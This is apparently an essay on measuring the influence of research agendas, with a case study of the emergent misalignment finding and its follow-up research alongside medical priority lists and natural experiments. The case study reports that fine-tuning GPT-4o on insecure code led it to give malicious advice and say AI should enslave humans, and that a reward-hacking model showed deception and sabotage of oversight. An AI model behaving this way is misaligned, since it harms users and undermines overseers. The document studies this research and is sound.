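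Citations of the list would still rise. If the behavior leads to 80 papers in the first year and 160 in the second, and a quarter of them cite the list by convention, the list will collect 20 citations and then 40. All 240 papers would exist without the list. Suppose the list did prompt eight more papers in the first year, and a quarter of those cite it too. The first year's count would be 22 instead of 20, and nobody could detect the difference from the total.

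The list will usually come out first as well, because a list takes days to write and experiments take months.

### Four shared causes and their traces

New model behavior is often the easiest shared cause to spot. If a surprising result is driving the research, papers will tend to open with that result, reuse its data and try to reproduce or explain it. Some teams will have started before the agenda came out, or without having heard of it. If people had raised most of the agenda's questions in the first few days after the result, before the agenda came out, they probably didn't need the agenda to think of them.

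Cheaper access to models can let a student run an experiment that only a large company could run before. People who write agendas notice this and list such experiments, and other researchers run them on their own. The methods sections show which models the papers used, and an evaluator can check whether the projects began soon after a company released a model or cut its prices. If cheaper access is the cause, papers using the same models should also become more common on subjects that no agenda mentions.

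New funding can also be a shared cause. A call for proposals can lead experts to write an agenda and other researchers to write applications, and an evaluator can usually tell this from the dates of the call and the acknowledgments in the papers. But the funder may have taken its priorities from the agenda, as Open Philanthropy may have done with *Concrete Problems*. In that case, the funding is one way the agenda influenced research, and treating it as a rival explanation would understate that influence. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether the funder would have issued the call without the agenda.

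When a field gains researchers, it publishes more papers on nearly every problem, whether or not an agenda lists it. Suppose a field publishes 200 papers a year, 20 of them on side effects, and five years later publishes 1,000, with 100 on side effects. Research on side effects has grown fivefold, but its share is still 10%, which suggests that the field grew without shifting toward the problem. But an agenda may have attracted some of the new researchers, in which case comparing shares would leave out part of its effect.

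The 383 papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* become more numerous from 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* came out, so the agenda can easily look like the cause of the growth. Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote the review, reasonably assume that deep learning caused part of the growth, but they do not test this. The agenda is a poor explanation for the beginning of the growth, because many peer-reviewed papers published in 2016 must have been under way before the agenda appeared in late June.

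The review can't show how much the agenda contributed after that. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted papers per year without comparing the total with the growth of machine learning as a whole. Their largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data. That topic wasn't one of the agenda's five problems, though it is close to one of them, distributional shift. They also found some papers by following references from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems* and a 2015 list of research priorities. This added only 117 candidates to the 2,666 from database searches, but the agenda still helped determine which papers were in the sample.

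### A surprising finding and a list of problems

Emergent misalignment is a good test case because a finding and an agenda came out within days of each other and much of the discussion is public. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code without telling the user. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, here 6,000 answers to coding requests. Afterwards, the model's answers on subjects unrelated to code included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the training requests included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

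In slides for a later talk, Betley and colleagues call this finding "a coincidental discovery" from their earlier research on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. They posted the paper on February 25, 2025, and the software blogger Simon Willison quoted its abstract the same day.

The team's agenda, *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, was online by March 1, when a forum comment linked to it. It contains 22 problems in six groups: training data, the training process, learning from examples in a prompt, evaluation, what happens inside the model, and similar effects that don't involve misalignment. In the first paragraph, the team writes that "many people expressed interest in doing some follow-up work", so those people wanted to work on the topic before they had seen the list.

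A 2025 review of AI safety research counts 17 papers on emergent misalignment and calls the topic "a new agenda which quickly led to a stream of exciting work". The words "a new agenda" link to the list of problems. If they refer to that list, the reviewers are claiming that it led to the papers. But safety researchers also use "agenda" to mean a line of research, and the review has one entry for each line of research. In that sense, the finding opened up a topic, many people took it up, and the link is just a convenient place to read more. The reviewers probably meant something closer to the second reading, which is also much easier to defend, but someone who follows the link could easily assume the first.

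### What the follow-up research cites

In their talk, Betley and colleagues named four follow-up papers, all from June 2025, and two blog posts. One of the papers came from their own group. Another, from OpenAI, was *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which showed that training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health and car maintenance, also made it broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues write that their research builds directly on Betley and colleagues' finding. They cite that finding but not the list of problems. They had no rule against citing forum posts, since their reference list includes six from LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

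Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argued that training on insecure code wears away a model's earlier safety training, so the model goes back to how it behaved before that safety training. Giordani also cited only the finding, which the paper describes as having "sparked a massive conversation", and used its data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for ways to prevent the problem while a customer fine-tunes a company's model. They credited the finding and reused its insecure code, test questions and training settings.

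Informal research also started from the emergent misalignment finding. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes reproducing the misaligned model, experimenting with it, and then forming and testing a hypothesis. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduces the finding by changing a single layer of a smaller model and credits one of its methods to a blog post on a different subject.

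A copy of the list shows five forum posts and comments that link to it: the announcement of the finding, a newsletter, a catalog of project lists and two comments. None reports a follow-up experiment. Later papers do cite forum discussions of the topic, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites at least two. Some paper may well cite the list, but it clearly hasn't become the usual reference for emergent misalignment, whereas the finding has.

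Anyone judging the list by its citations would therefore give it almost no credit. That could be a mistake, since the researchers may have read the list and cited only the finding. The next step is to compare their work with the suggestions in the list.

### Matches between the list and the research

Some of the early matches came from the team itself, which had written that it planned to try some of the problems. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment* on April 23, less than two months after the list appeared, Owain Evans (2025), a co-author on the finding, reported that the effect also occurs in reasoning models and in models with no training on human preferences. The list had proposed testing both. By July the team had results for base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. When the format cast the model as an assistant, about 58% of answers were misaligned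 after training on insecure code, compared with about 3% after training on secure code.

A year later, four members of the original team and Jan Dubiński published *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained models on insecure code and then on harmless conversations, which is close to a combination the list had suggested. After 10,000 harmless examples, one GPT-4o model seemed fine on the usual questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when its instructions were about coding. These projects show that the team carried out its own plans.

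Outsiders' research matches the list too, but in each case the idea could easily have come from somewhere else.

| Problem on the list | Who worked on it | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Find other training data with the same effect | Wang and colleagues | Ordinary practice after a surprising result |
| Mix harmless examples into the data | Kaczér and colleagues | Papers from 2024 on adding safety data during fine-tuning |
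| Reward a model in an environment where it can cheat | Wang and colleagues | A separate study of cheating models |
| Explain why the effect occurs | Giordani | The finding's abstract, which asks this question |

Most problems on the list are so broad that nearly any follow-up study would match one. "Try different models" and "Why does that happen?" would occur to almost anyone who read the finding. A match with a more specific suggestion is better evidence that the list influenced a study. One such suggestion is to test how different ratios of secure and insecure code affect the model, and Wang and colleagues ran almost exactly that experiment. They found mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure, while with health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. But they say they wanted to know how much of a dataset someone must check, which is a practical question for a company that trains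 models.

Their experiments on cheating are harder to interpret. The list included the question of whether training a model by reward in an environment it could exploit would make it misaligned. Wang and colleagues used a model from a separate study that had learned to cheat on programming tests. They found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. They describe their question as "a natural question raised by" the earlier finding, and they thank Evans, among others, for feedback. Only the people involved could say whether the idea came from the list, from a conversation with Evans or from the cheating model they already had.

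### Where the commenters got their ideas

The comments under the list are some of the best evidence, because people said where their ideas came from without being asked. One commenter proposed four follow-up studies, including one on whether training on sexually explicit material would have the same effect, and explained, "I originally posted these on the first emergent misalignment post". The finding had prompted those ideas, and the list was a better place to post them.

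Another commenter pasted in a theory and a detailed research plan that they had posted on Twitter a couple of days earlier. They wanted to find out how small a change to a model could still make it broadly misaligned, and one of the June papers later answered much the same question. The tweet came before the comment but not necessarily before the list, so it is weaker evidence than the first comment. The two commenters are also not a random sample, and people whose ideas came straight from the list had less reason to comment.

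There is also evidence of the other three shared causes. According to the list, one GPT-4o training run costs about $32, which many students could afford. Kaczér and colleagues chose small open models partly to keep costs manageable. One comment directed readers to Open Philanthropy's existing call for technical safety proposals, so money for such projects was available regardless of the list. Participants in ARENA, a training program for safety engineers, reproduced the effect with dangerous medical advice in *Emergent misalignment and realignment* during the program's final project week. They needed a project that week, and a striking result that was cheap to reproduce would have appealed to them even without the list.

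Reputation may be a fifth shared cause. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a personal blog post about the topic's history, jeakwon suggests that people took notice partly because Evans's group was known for uncomfortable results about language models. The same reputation would have drawn readers to the list.

Given this evidence, the finding probably caused most of the follow-up research, and the four papers from June 2025 would likely have appeared without the list. The list's effect was probably small, but it is hard to measure because the two documents came out so close together that a burst of projects in March 2025 could be a response to either. If the list had appeared in September and research had jumped again in October, there would be better reason to credit the list.

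### What an agenda can add to a shared cause

Someone who helped write the agenda could accept all this and still reply that the agenda was useful. A surprising result makes people want to work on a topic, but they can't learn from it which experiments are already under way, which mistakes to avoid or how to begin. An agenda can provide this information, and some projects might fail or never start without it.

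In the case of emergent misalignment, the weakest part of this reply is the claim that the agenda divided up the work. The team chose not to keep a record of who was doing what, because it thought the problems were open-ended enough that separate groups probably wouldn't duplicate each other. Several groups overlapped anyway. Wang and colleagues describe three of the June papers as concurrent with their own, and one of those also found a direction in a model's internal activity that controls misalignment. The overlap was still useful, since the papers' results support each other. If an agenda did divide up the work, there should be evidence of people changing course, such as a researcher who dropped an experiment after learning that another group had claimed it.

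The warnings are more promising. The team warned that two models trained in exactly the same way can differ in how misaligned they become, and recommended training at least a couple of models for each setup. It added that small changes to the test questions can matter a lot. A newcomer who didn't know this might train one model, see no misalignment and give up.

Something like that seems to have happened in the comments. One person fine-tuned a Gemini model on the insecure code, asked each question five times and found no misaligned answers. Someone replied with a suggestion for a different question format and a warning that five tries might be too few, since one of the affected models gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, five answers to a question would include no misaligned ones about 77% of the time. If the first commenter had tried again and succeeded, the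 list would deserve some credit for giving them a place to get help.

If a team's drafts showed that it moved from one training run to several after reading the list, that would be evidence that the warnings worked. A finished paper that uses several runs is much weaker evidence, because careful researchers use several anyway. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of each model in their main comparison, while most of the results Kaczér and colleagues report come from single runs, but neither fact shows whether anyone had read the advice.

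The list may also have made the research easier to start. It gave a price, recommended OpenAI's fine-tuning service to beginners, explained the service's restrictions and linked to the code. An evaluator could check whether this helped by asking first-time researchers how they got their first result and how long it took. The team had invited people to contact it, so its messages from March 2025 might show who was stuck and what helped them. Researchers can also get such help elsewhere. Several people in the comments had struggled to produce the effect in Llama, a family of open models. One of them got a single bad answer, then ran 1,000 more tests without finding another like it. A later comment reported that Llama models do show the effect with a different dataset, which one of the June papers had released.

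The list's strangest suggestions might provide the clearest evidence. Researchers could easily think of trying a new dataset on their own, but the team also proposed training a model to recommend harsh penances for sins, to see whether it became religious in general. If an unconnected group published that experiment, the list would be the most likely source of the idea, even without a citation.

A team with another surprising result could wait two months before publishing its list and record which projects had already begun, to see what the result had prompted by itself. But newcomers would have no advice during those two months, which is a lot to give up for a better measurement.

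## Comparing listed problems with problems left off the list

The list of open problems in emergent misalignment came out so soon after the finding that the dates of later papers can't separate the effects of the two. Comparing topics sometimes can, because anything that prompted both the agenda and the research should also increase research on similar problems the agenda leaves out. If research on the listed problems grows faster, the agenda may be responsible for the difference.

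An evaluator making this comparison counts all papers on each problem, whether or not they cite the agenda. The count includes papers that took their problem from the agenda without mentioning it, and ceremonial citations can't inflate the total. The result estimates the agenda's effect on a whole body of work, so evaluators can't use it to identify which papers the agenda influenced.

### The calculation

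Suppose an agenda lists five problems, and an evaluator finds five similar ones that it leaves out. In the year before the agenda, researchers published an average of 20 papers on each problem in both groups. Five years later, they published an average of 80 on each listed problem and 65 on each unlisted one.

The raw rise for a listed problem is 60 papers a year. But the unlisted problems gained 45 without being on the list, so the listed ones would probably have gained about 45 anyway. The estimated effect of the agenda is the remaining 15:

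(80 − 20) − (65 − 20) = 60 − 45 = 15

Economists call this method *difference-in-differences* because it subtracts one before-and-after difference from another. In this example, crediting the agenda with the whole rise would overstate its effect fourfold.

The method assumes that both groups would have grown alike without the agenda. If they start at different sizes, the evaluator has to decide whether "alike" means gaining the same number of papers or growing by the same proportion. Suppose the unlisted problems had gone from 40 papers to 130. They would have gained 90 papers while the listed problems gained 60, so subtraction would give an effect of −30. But the unlisted problems would have grown to 3.25 times their old size, and the same proportional growth would have taken the listed problems from 20 papers to 65. They reached 80, so the estimate is 15 again. Proportional growth is usually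 the better assumption when a whole field is expanding, but the evaluator should choose before seeing the results.

### Where the extra papers came from

The calculation also assumes that the agenda had no effect on the unlisted problems, which is false if it drew researchers away from them. If a researcher drops an unlisted problem to work on a listed one, the listed group gains a paper and the unlisted group loses one, so the gap between them grows by two papers.

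The same gap of 15 is therefore consistent with quite different effects:

| Source of the extra papers | Papers per problem without the agenda, in both groups | Gain for a listed problem | Loss for an unlisted problem | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new work | 65 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Half from unlisted problems | 70 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All from unlisted problems | 72.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

In the last row, both groups would have reached 72.5 without the agenda. The agenda moved 7.5 papers a year from each unlisted problem to a listed one without changing the field's total. That could still be worthwhile if the listed problems are more important, but a funder who wanted more safety research overall would not have got it.

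Researchers may also have moved to the listed problems from a safety topic in neither group, such as interpretability. The estimate of 15 would then be right for the listed problems, but the field's total would again be unchanged. To check for displacement, an evaluator can look up what researchers who published on the listed problems worked on before. If many of them came from the comparison problems, the true gain is probably closer to 7.5 than to 15.

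An agenda can also increase research on the problems it leaves out. A student who discovers AI safety through the agenda may end up working on something else. If ten of the 65 papers on each unlisted problem came about this way, each problem, listed or unlisted, would have had only 55 papers without the agenda. The agenda would then have added 25 papers on each listed problem, so the estimate of 15 would be too low.

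### Why the groups might have grown apart anyway

People who write agendas tend to choose problems that look ready for progress, and they often know what their colleagues plan to do next, so they may list problems that were already about to attract more research. For example, PERUKI, a research network in children's emergency medicine, published a list of priorities in 2015 based on questions from its own members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that multi-centre studies have since addressed most of those priorities. It also acknowledges that the professionals who contributed "may have had their own research agendas".

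Counts from earlier years help detect this. If the listed problems had been gaining three papers a year on the unlisted ones before the agenda came out, five more years of the same trend would produce the whole gap of 15. If the two groups had grown at the same rate for several years and diverged only after the agenda came out, the agenda is a more plausible cause. Even then, the people who chose the listed problems may have known about something that didn't yet show in the counts, such as a simulator that a laboratory was about to release.

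A better comparison group would be problems that nearly made the agenda. The James Lind Alliance, a British body that brings patients and clinicians together to set medical research priorities, routinely produces such groups. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) explains that each partnership narrows a long list of 40 to 70 questions to a shortlist of 20 to 30, and then to a Top 10. The recommended process includes publishing both the shortlist and the Top 10. The questions ranked 11th and 12th are probably about as promising as those ranked 9th and 10th, so a difference in what happened to them would be evidence about the list's effect. AI safety organizers could allow the same comparison by publishing the problems they cut.

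Changes in vocabulary can also create a gap. Before 2016, a roboticist might have written about "avoiding collateral damage", and a few years later about "negative side effects". A search for the second phrase would show rapid growth even if nobody had changed what they worked on.

Reviews of the field can have this problem. The database search for *AI Safety for Everyone* required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. The reviewers then excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. These rules are sensible for a review of AI safety. But if *Concrete Problems* persuaded people to describe their usual work as safety research, more of that work would have met the criteria after 2016 than before, and the change in description would look like growth in safety research.

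To fix this, the evaluator can label papers by what the researchers did. The evaluator can describe each problem without using the agenda's terms and apply the same description to old and new papers. The person or language model doing the labeling should see the methods and results but not the introduction, the references or the date.

Roytburg and Miller labeled papers based on their text. They started with 102,329 conference papers, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords on safety or ethics, and used a language model to screen the matches, which left 6,442. Their collection starts in 2020, too late for a before-and-after comparison of *Concrete Problems*, but it could provide data on the early years for a similar comparison of a newer agenda. They took their keywords from surveys of the two fields, so anyone extending the method to papers from 2012 would need to add older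 synonyms and check the labels against a hand-coded sample.

The last difficulty is that agendas list few problems. Suppose the rise in papers varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 20. With five problems in each group, the 95% margin of error on the estimate of 15 is about 29 either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from −14 to 44. Reducing the margin to 15 would take about 15 problems in each group.

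Collecting more papers on the same ten problems would help much less, because papers on one problem tend not to be independent. A single popular benchmark can lead to 30 of them. *Concrete Problems* lists only five problems, so even a complete count of the relevant papers would probably leave its effect uncertain. The 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* would be far too few, since they cover eight types of risk, with an average of 48 papers per type across all years.

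### What happened to medical priority lists

Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this for an AI safety agenda. Medical researchers have more often checked whether anyone took up a published list of priorities, but their studies usually lack either a count from before the list was published or a comparison group.

In 2013, the health department of KwaZulu-Natal, a South African province, held four workshops that produced 1,018 priority questions. It posted them online and sent them to the heads of the province's research organizations. Khumalo, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Prioritising health research in KwaZulu-Natal*, compared the questions with 1,235 research projects at public health facilities between January 2014 and March 2017. They sorted both into 32 themes. Each of 23 themes made up a larger share of the questions than of the projects. Non-communicable diseases,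 such as diabetes, made up 0.1% of the questions but 9.2% of the projects.

Khumalo and colleagues conclude that a large gap separated the priorities from the research. That seems right, but the gap doesn't show that the list had no effect, because they didn't count projects from before 2013. HIV made up 8.3% of the questions and 4.2% of the projects. If HIV had made up only 2% of projects before the workshops, the list might have doubled that share and still appeared to have failed.

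The figure of 23 themes also overstates the problem. Three themes (clinical management, epidemiology and non-communicable diseases) accounted for 41% of the projects but only 7% of the questions. Because shares have to add up to 100%, most other themes were bound to have a smaller share of the projects than of the questions. Human resources management was one of these, with 10.1% of the questions and 10% of the projects.

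Tan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-sectional bibliometric analysis of care phases*, sorted research published in five leading intensive care journals in 2012 and 2022, before and after a James Lind Alliance list of priorities for intensive care. Two of the top three priorities were identifying seriously ill patients early and supporting patients' recovery after they leave intensive care. The share of papers on recovery and follow-up rose from 1.8% to 4.5%, while the share on emergencies and care before admission went from 3.7% to 3.3%.

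The list would look like a success to someone who considered only recovery, and a failure if they considered only early care. The largest increase was in respiratory research, from 19.1% to 26.6%, and Tan and colleagues suggest that changes in funding during the COVID-19 pandemic may explain part of it. The pandemic may have increased interest in recovery too. With only two priorities to compare and a pandemic that may have affected the results, we can't tell what effect the list itself had.

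The evidence is similarly mixed for research on the health of women veterans in the United States, for which a research network published an agenda in 2011. According to *An Evidence Map of the Women Veterans’ Health Research Literature (2008–2015)*, the number of articles rose from 135 in the four years to 2011 to 305 in the next four. Several neglected topics on the agenda, including reproductive health, grew rapidly. But research on long-term care and aging, also on the agenda, didn't change, and articles on prevention and screening fell from 11 to seven. Since the whole literature more than doubled, a listed topic could have doubled without any help from the agenda. The network began in 2010, so its other activities could also have caused some of the growth.

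Interviews suggest why some lists have little effect. Staley and colleagues spoke to 20 people who knew about 25 James Lind Alliance partnerships. Many of those who had led one doubted that announcing the priorities was enough. Somebody had to turn broad topics into research questions and find a suitable funder for each. Funders said the lists were only one of many influences on them. Seven years after a partnership on Lyme disease published its priorities, no research in the UK had addressed any of them.

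If an agenda's organizers also run workshops and lobby funders on behalf of the listed problems, a difference-in-differences estimate includes the effects of that work. A group that publishes a similar list and does nothing more should expect a smaller effect.

### A randomized experiment with Wikipedia

Choosing at random which topics to publicize ensures that nobody picked them because they were about to grow. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) had doctoral students write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and held back the rest until the experiment was over. The uploaded articles, or the pages they were merged into, averaged over 4,400 views a month.

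Thompson and Hanley then looked for the articles' wording in 50 leading chemistry journals. They scored how similar each journal paper's vocabulary was to each Wikipedia article's, giving rarer words more weight. They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers published three to nine months after it.

The similarity fell by 0.08 percentage points for the articles Thompson and Hanley had held back, because the language of chemistry was becoming less like theirs. It rose by 0.04 points for the uploaded articles. The 0.12-point difference is the estimated effect of being on Wikipedia. A before-and-after comparison of the uploaded articles alone would have found only a third of that effect. Thompson and Hanley estimate that a Wikipedia article changed about one in every 830 meaningful words in related papers.

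Citations would have missed nearly all of this influence, since only about 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly. Citing an encyclopedia is embarrassing and citing a famous agenda is respectable, so citation counts probably understate Wikipedia's influence and overstate an agenda's. Measuring influence from the text of the articles avoids both errors.

The change in wording appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but in methods sections it was too small to distinguish from zero. Thompson and Hanley suggest that the articles affected how chemists put their work in context rather than which experiments they ran. The equivalent for an agenda would be changing how researchers frame their work but not which projects they choose. But chemists had probably planned most of these papers before the upload, so there was little time for an effect on methods to appear. The estimate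 for methods is also so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the one on introductions. An experiment on agendas would have to run for years to show whether researchers chose different projects.

It would also need many readers. A second round, with 45 articles on econometrics (statistical methods for economics), attracted less than a thirtieth as many views per article as the chemistry round and couldn't show much either way. Randomizing a few dozen topics also doesn't guarantee that the two groups match. The held-back chemistry topics already had an average of 1,934 papers each, while the uploaded ones had 858. Chance could have produced that difference, and Thompson and Hanley reduced its effect by measuring changes from each group's own starting point.

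### A cancelled conference

In a natural experiment, an event that nobody planned sorts people or papers into groups. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start because of Hurricane Isaac. The program was already complete, so it listed all the papers that would have been presented.

de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared these papers with those from the association's three previous meetings. To allow for anything else that changed in 2012, they did the same for a similar conference in the Midwest that went ahead every year. In all, they followed 29,142 papers. The cancellation lowered a paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points within two years and five within four. Put the other way round, a conference that takes place raises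 the chance by about 40%.

They state their key assumption, which is that without the hurricane, the gap between 2012 papers and earlier ones would have been the same for both conferences. They couldn't test this directly, but they checked that the authors' publication records and affiliations had changed in similar ways at both meetings over the years. The Midwest conference took place in April, so the cancellation can't have affected who presented there, but it could have affected who got cited. If some authors cited Midwest papers in place of papers they would have heard at the cancelled meeting, the comparison would exaggerate the loss, just as displacement exaggerates an agenda's effect.

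*Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, used data on 17,467 academics and found that the cancellation made people 16% less likely to write a paper with somebody else on the program. But de Leon and McQuillin report no sign that participants later produced fewer papers, after adjusting for quality. The meeting seems to have changed who worked together more than how much they produced. An agenda that only caused displacement would show the same pattern.

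Similar accidents must sometimes keep problems off agendas. An editor may cut two problems to meet a page limit, or a storm may cancel the workshop where the organizers meant to present half their list. Such cases would be worth recording because the reason for the omission is unrelated to how promising the problems were.

### Work that two teams did separately

Occasionally a second team's work shows what would have happened without the first team. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a shared database, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit is public, neither can have copied the other's.

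Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. The races involved 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the database, or 5%. In each race the losing team had already finished, so it would have published the discovery first if the winner hadn't existed. The share of projects that somebody else would have completed is probably higher than 5%, because this count leaves out rivals who were a year behind or hadn't started.

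Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several such studies, in which the usual chance that another team publishes the same work first is around 2% to 3% per project. Treating this as a yearly chance, Clancy calculates that if a researcher drops an idea, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody publishes it in the next 20 years. Ideas that people already recognize as important attract more competitors. If the yearly chance for such an idea is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes it in 20 years falls to 12%.

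The problems on an agenda are more like the second kind, since well-known researchers have called them important. Somebody would probably have worked on reward hacking without *Concrete Problems*, but a particular thesis on one kind of reward hacking might never have been written. But people may see a problem as important because it is on the agenda, in which case the agenda is part of the reason there are competitors.

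An evaluator could look for pairs of teams that reached the same result independently, one after reading the agenda and the other without having heard of it. The second team's paper would be good evidence that the agenda made little difference to whether the result appeared. Clancy describes a way to find candidate pairs automatically, by searching for two papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. The management scholar Michaël Bikard used this method to identify 10,927 pairs of papers in PubMed, a medical database. Finding no pair would prove little, because a second team may have given up when the first one published.

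### A test for a future agenda

The organizers of a new agenda could find out its effect by publishing a random half of their problems first. It might work like this:

1. Collect 40 problems that the organizers consider equally worth publishing, and set aside any that are urgent.
2. Match them in pairs by subject, difficulty and number of recent papers.
3. Write a plain description of each problem for labeling papers later, and register the plan for the analysis.
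4. Toss a coin for each pair. Publish the 20 winners now and the other 20 after two years.
5. At the end of the two years, count papers, preprints and substantial forum posts on all 40, whether or not they cite the agenda.
6. Compare the changes in the two halves, and ask a sample of authors what they would otherwise have worked on.

The coin tosses would prevent the organizers from favoring problems that were about to grow, but researchers might still leave the withheld problems for the published ones. To measure this displacement, the organizers could publish a quarter of the problems in some subject areas and three quarters in others, again at random. If the withheld problems grew less in the areas with more published ones, displacement would be the likely reason.

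Even 40 problems may be too few. If the rise in papers again had a standard deviation of 20, and the true effect were 15 papers a year, the experiment would detect it only about two times in three. Good matching would raise that chance. An effect of five papers a year would probably go undetected, so failing to find an effect wouldn't prove that the agenda did nothing.

The withheld problems would be hard to keep secret. If 100 people help write the agenda, all of them will know these problems, and some will mention them to students or work on them themselves. Leaks would lead to more research on the withheld problems, which would make the agenda look less effective than it was. A small group of organizers could keep the full list to themselves, but they would lose the advice and prestige that a large group brings. Half an agenda might also impress readers less than a whole one, so the experiment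 could reduce the effect it was meant to measure.

The main ethical objection is that a withheld problem could turn out to matter. Publishing it might have prompted somebody to find a dangerous flaw a year sooner. Exempting urgent problems from the delay helps only if the organizers can recognize them. But funders already spend money on agendas without knowing whether they work, and delaying 20 problems by two years could improve decisions about many later agendas. Organizers should at least say publicly that a second half of the list is coming, even though this may lead a few people to wait for it.

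A milder version would publish all 40 problems at once and choose 20 at random for extra help, such as starter code, a talk or a small grant. Nobody would have to keep any problems secret. The experiment would measure the effect of the help rather than the effect of being listed, but that may be more useful to a funder deciding what to do after an agenda comes out.

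## Weighing the evidence together: research on side effects

Comparing topics can't show whether an agenda caused a particular project. The evidence for judging that is usually a citation, a few dates and perhaps an interview or an acknowledgment. Counting the pieces for and against would be a mistake, because one dated email can outweigh a dozen citations.

### Tests from process tracing

Political scientists have a similar difficulty when they try to explain an event they can't repeat, such as a war. One of their methods is *process tracing*, in which the researcher lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. Some evidence is useful mainly because its absence weakens an explanation, and other evidence mainly because its presence supports one.

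A claim must pass a *hoop test* to remain possible. If an agenda prompted a project, somebody on the team must have known about the agenda before the project began. A claim that fails this test is almost certainly false. Passing is only weak evidence for the claim, because many unrelated projects also began after the agenda came out.

*Smoking-gun* evidence would nearly prove a claim. An example is an email from the week the agenda came out that reads, "Let's drop the drones and do the second problem on this list." Few teams write such emails and fewer keep them, so not finding one hardly counts against the claim.

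A *straw in the wind* is weak evidence for a claim. It is slightly more likely to appear if the claim is true, but it often appears even if the claim is false.

In principle, evidence could also be doubly decisive, confirming one explanation and ruling out all the others. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programs, warns that evaluators rarely have such evidence.

*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, a newsletter on research methods, describes these tests as drawing informally on Bayesian logic, in which each piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of a claim. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that an agenda prompted a project. If it did, the dates will fit about 98% of the time, allowing for faulty records. If it didn't, they might still fit 60% of the time. Dates that fit then raise the chance to only about 15%, while dates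 that don't fit lower it to about half a percent.

Suppose also that 10% of teams prompted by an agenda leave behind an email like the one above, compared with 0.5% of other teams. Finding the email raises the chance that the agenda prompted the research from 10% to 69%. Searching for it without success lowers the chance only to 9%.

The evidence from the earlier checks fits into this scheme roughly as follows.

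| Evidence | Usual role | What would change its role |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Straw in the wind | A passage that explains how the agenda changed the project |
| Date | Hoop test | Doubt about who saw a draft, which turns it into a straw in the wind |
| Interview | Straw in the wind | A specific, unprompted account with records to support it, which can come close to a smoking gun |
| Acknowledgment | Straw in the wind | A note that credits the agenda, or one of its authors, with a particular idea |

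Authors leave out many of their influences, so the agenda may have influenced papers that don't cite it. Citations therefore shouldn't be used as a hoop test for influence.

The strength of a piece of evidence also depends on the claim it is used to support. The email about the drones would nearly prove that the agenda prompted the project, but it would be only weak evidence that the team would never have done the project otherwise.

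### A worked example

If a project began after the team could have heard of the agenda, 10% is a reasonable starting estimate for the chance that the team would not have done it within two years without the agenda. This is below the survey's rate of about 20% for a major influence, because an agenda can influence a project without being necessary for it. It is also within the 6% to 12% range suggested earlier for the chance that an agenda motivated such a project.

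Each piece of evidence then gets a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the updated odds. A chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.11 | 10% |
| An author names the agenda as the source of the question | 5 | 0.56 | 36% |
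| The paper thanks one of the agenda's authors | 1.5 | 0.83 | 45% |
| An independent team did the same work without the agenda | 0.5 | 0.42 | 29% |

These ratios are assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The ratio of 5 would be right if 60% of authors whose projects depended on the agenda named it as the source, compared with 12% of other authors. A higher ratio would be too strong because interviewees can misremember or credit the agenda out of politeness, and because the team might soon have come across the question elsewhere. The acknowledgment gets only 1.5 because the person thanked may only have commented on a draft.

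The other team's work halves the odds that the claim is true because it shows that people could get the idea without the agenda. It doesn't refute the claim, since this team might still have missed the idea. But if the claim were that *nobody* would have done the project within two years, and the other team had finished in that time, the claim would have failed a hoop test.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the same three ratios, a starting estimate of 5% gives 16%, and one of 20% gives 48%. An evaluator who reports "29%" should therefore also report the assumptions, or say only that the claim is more likely false than true.

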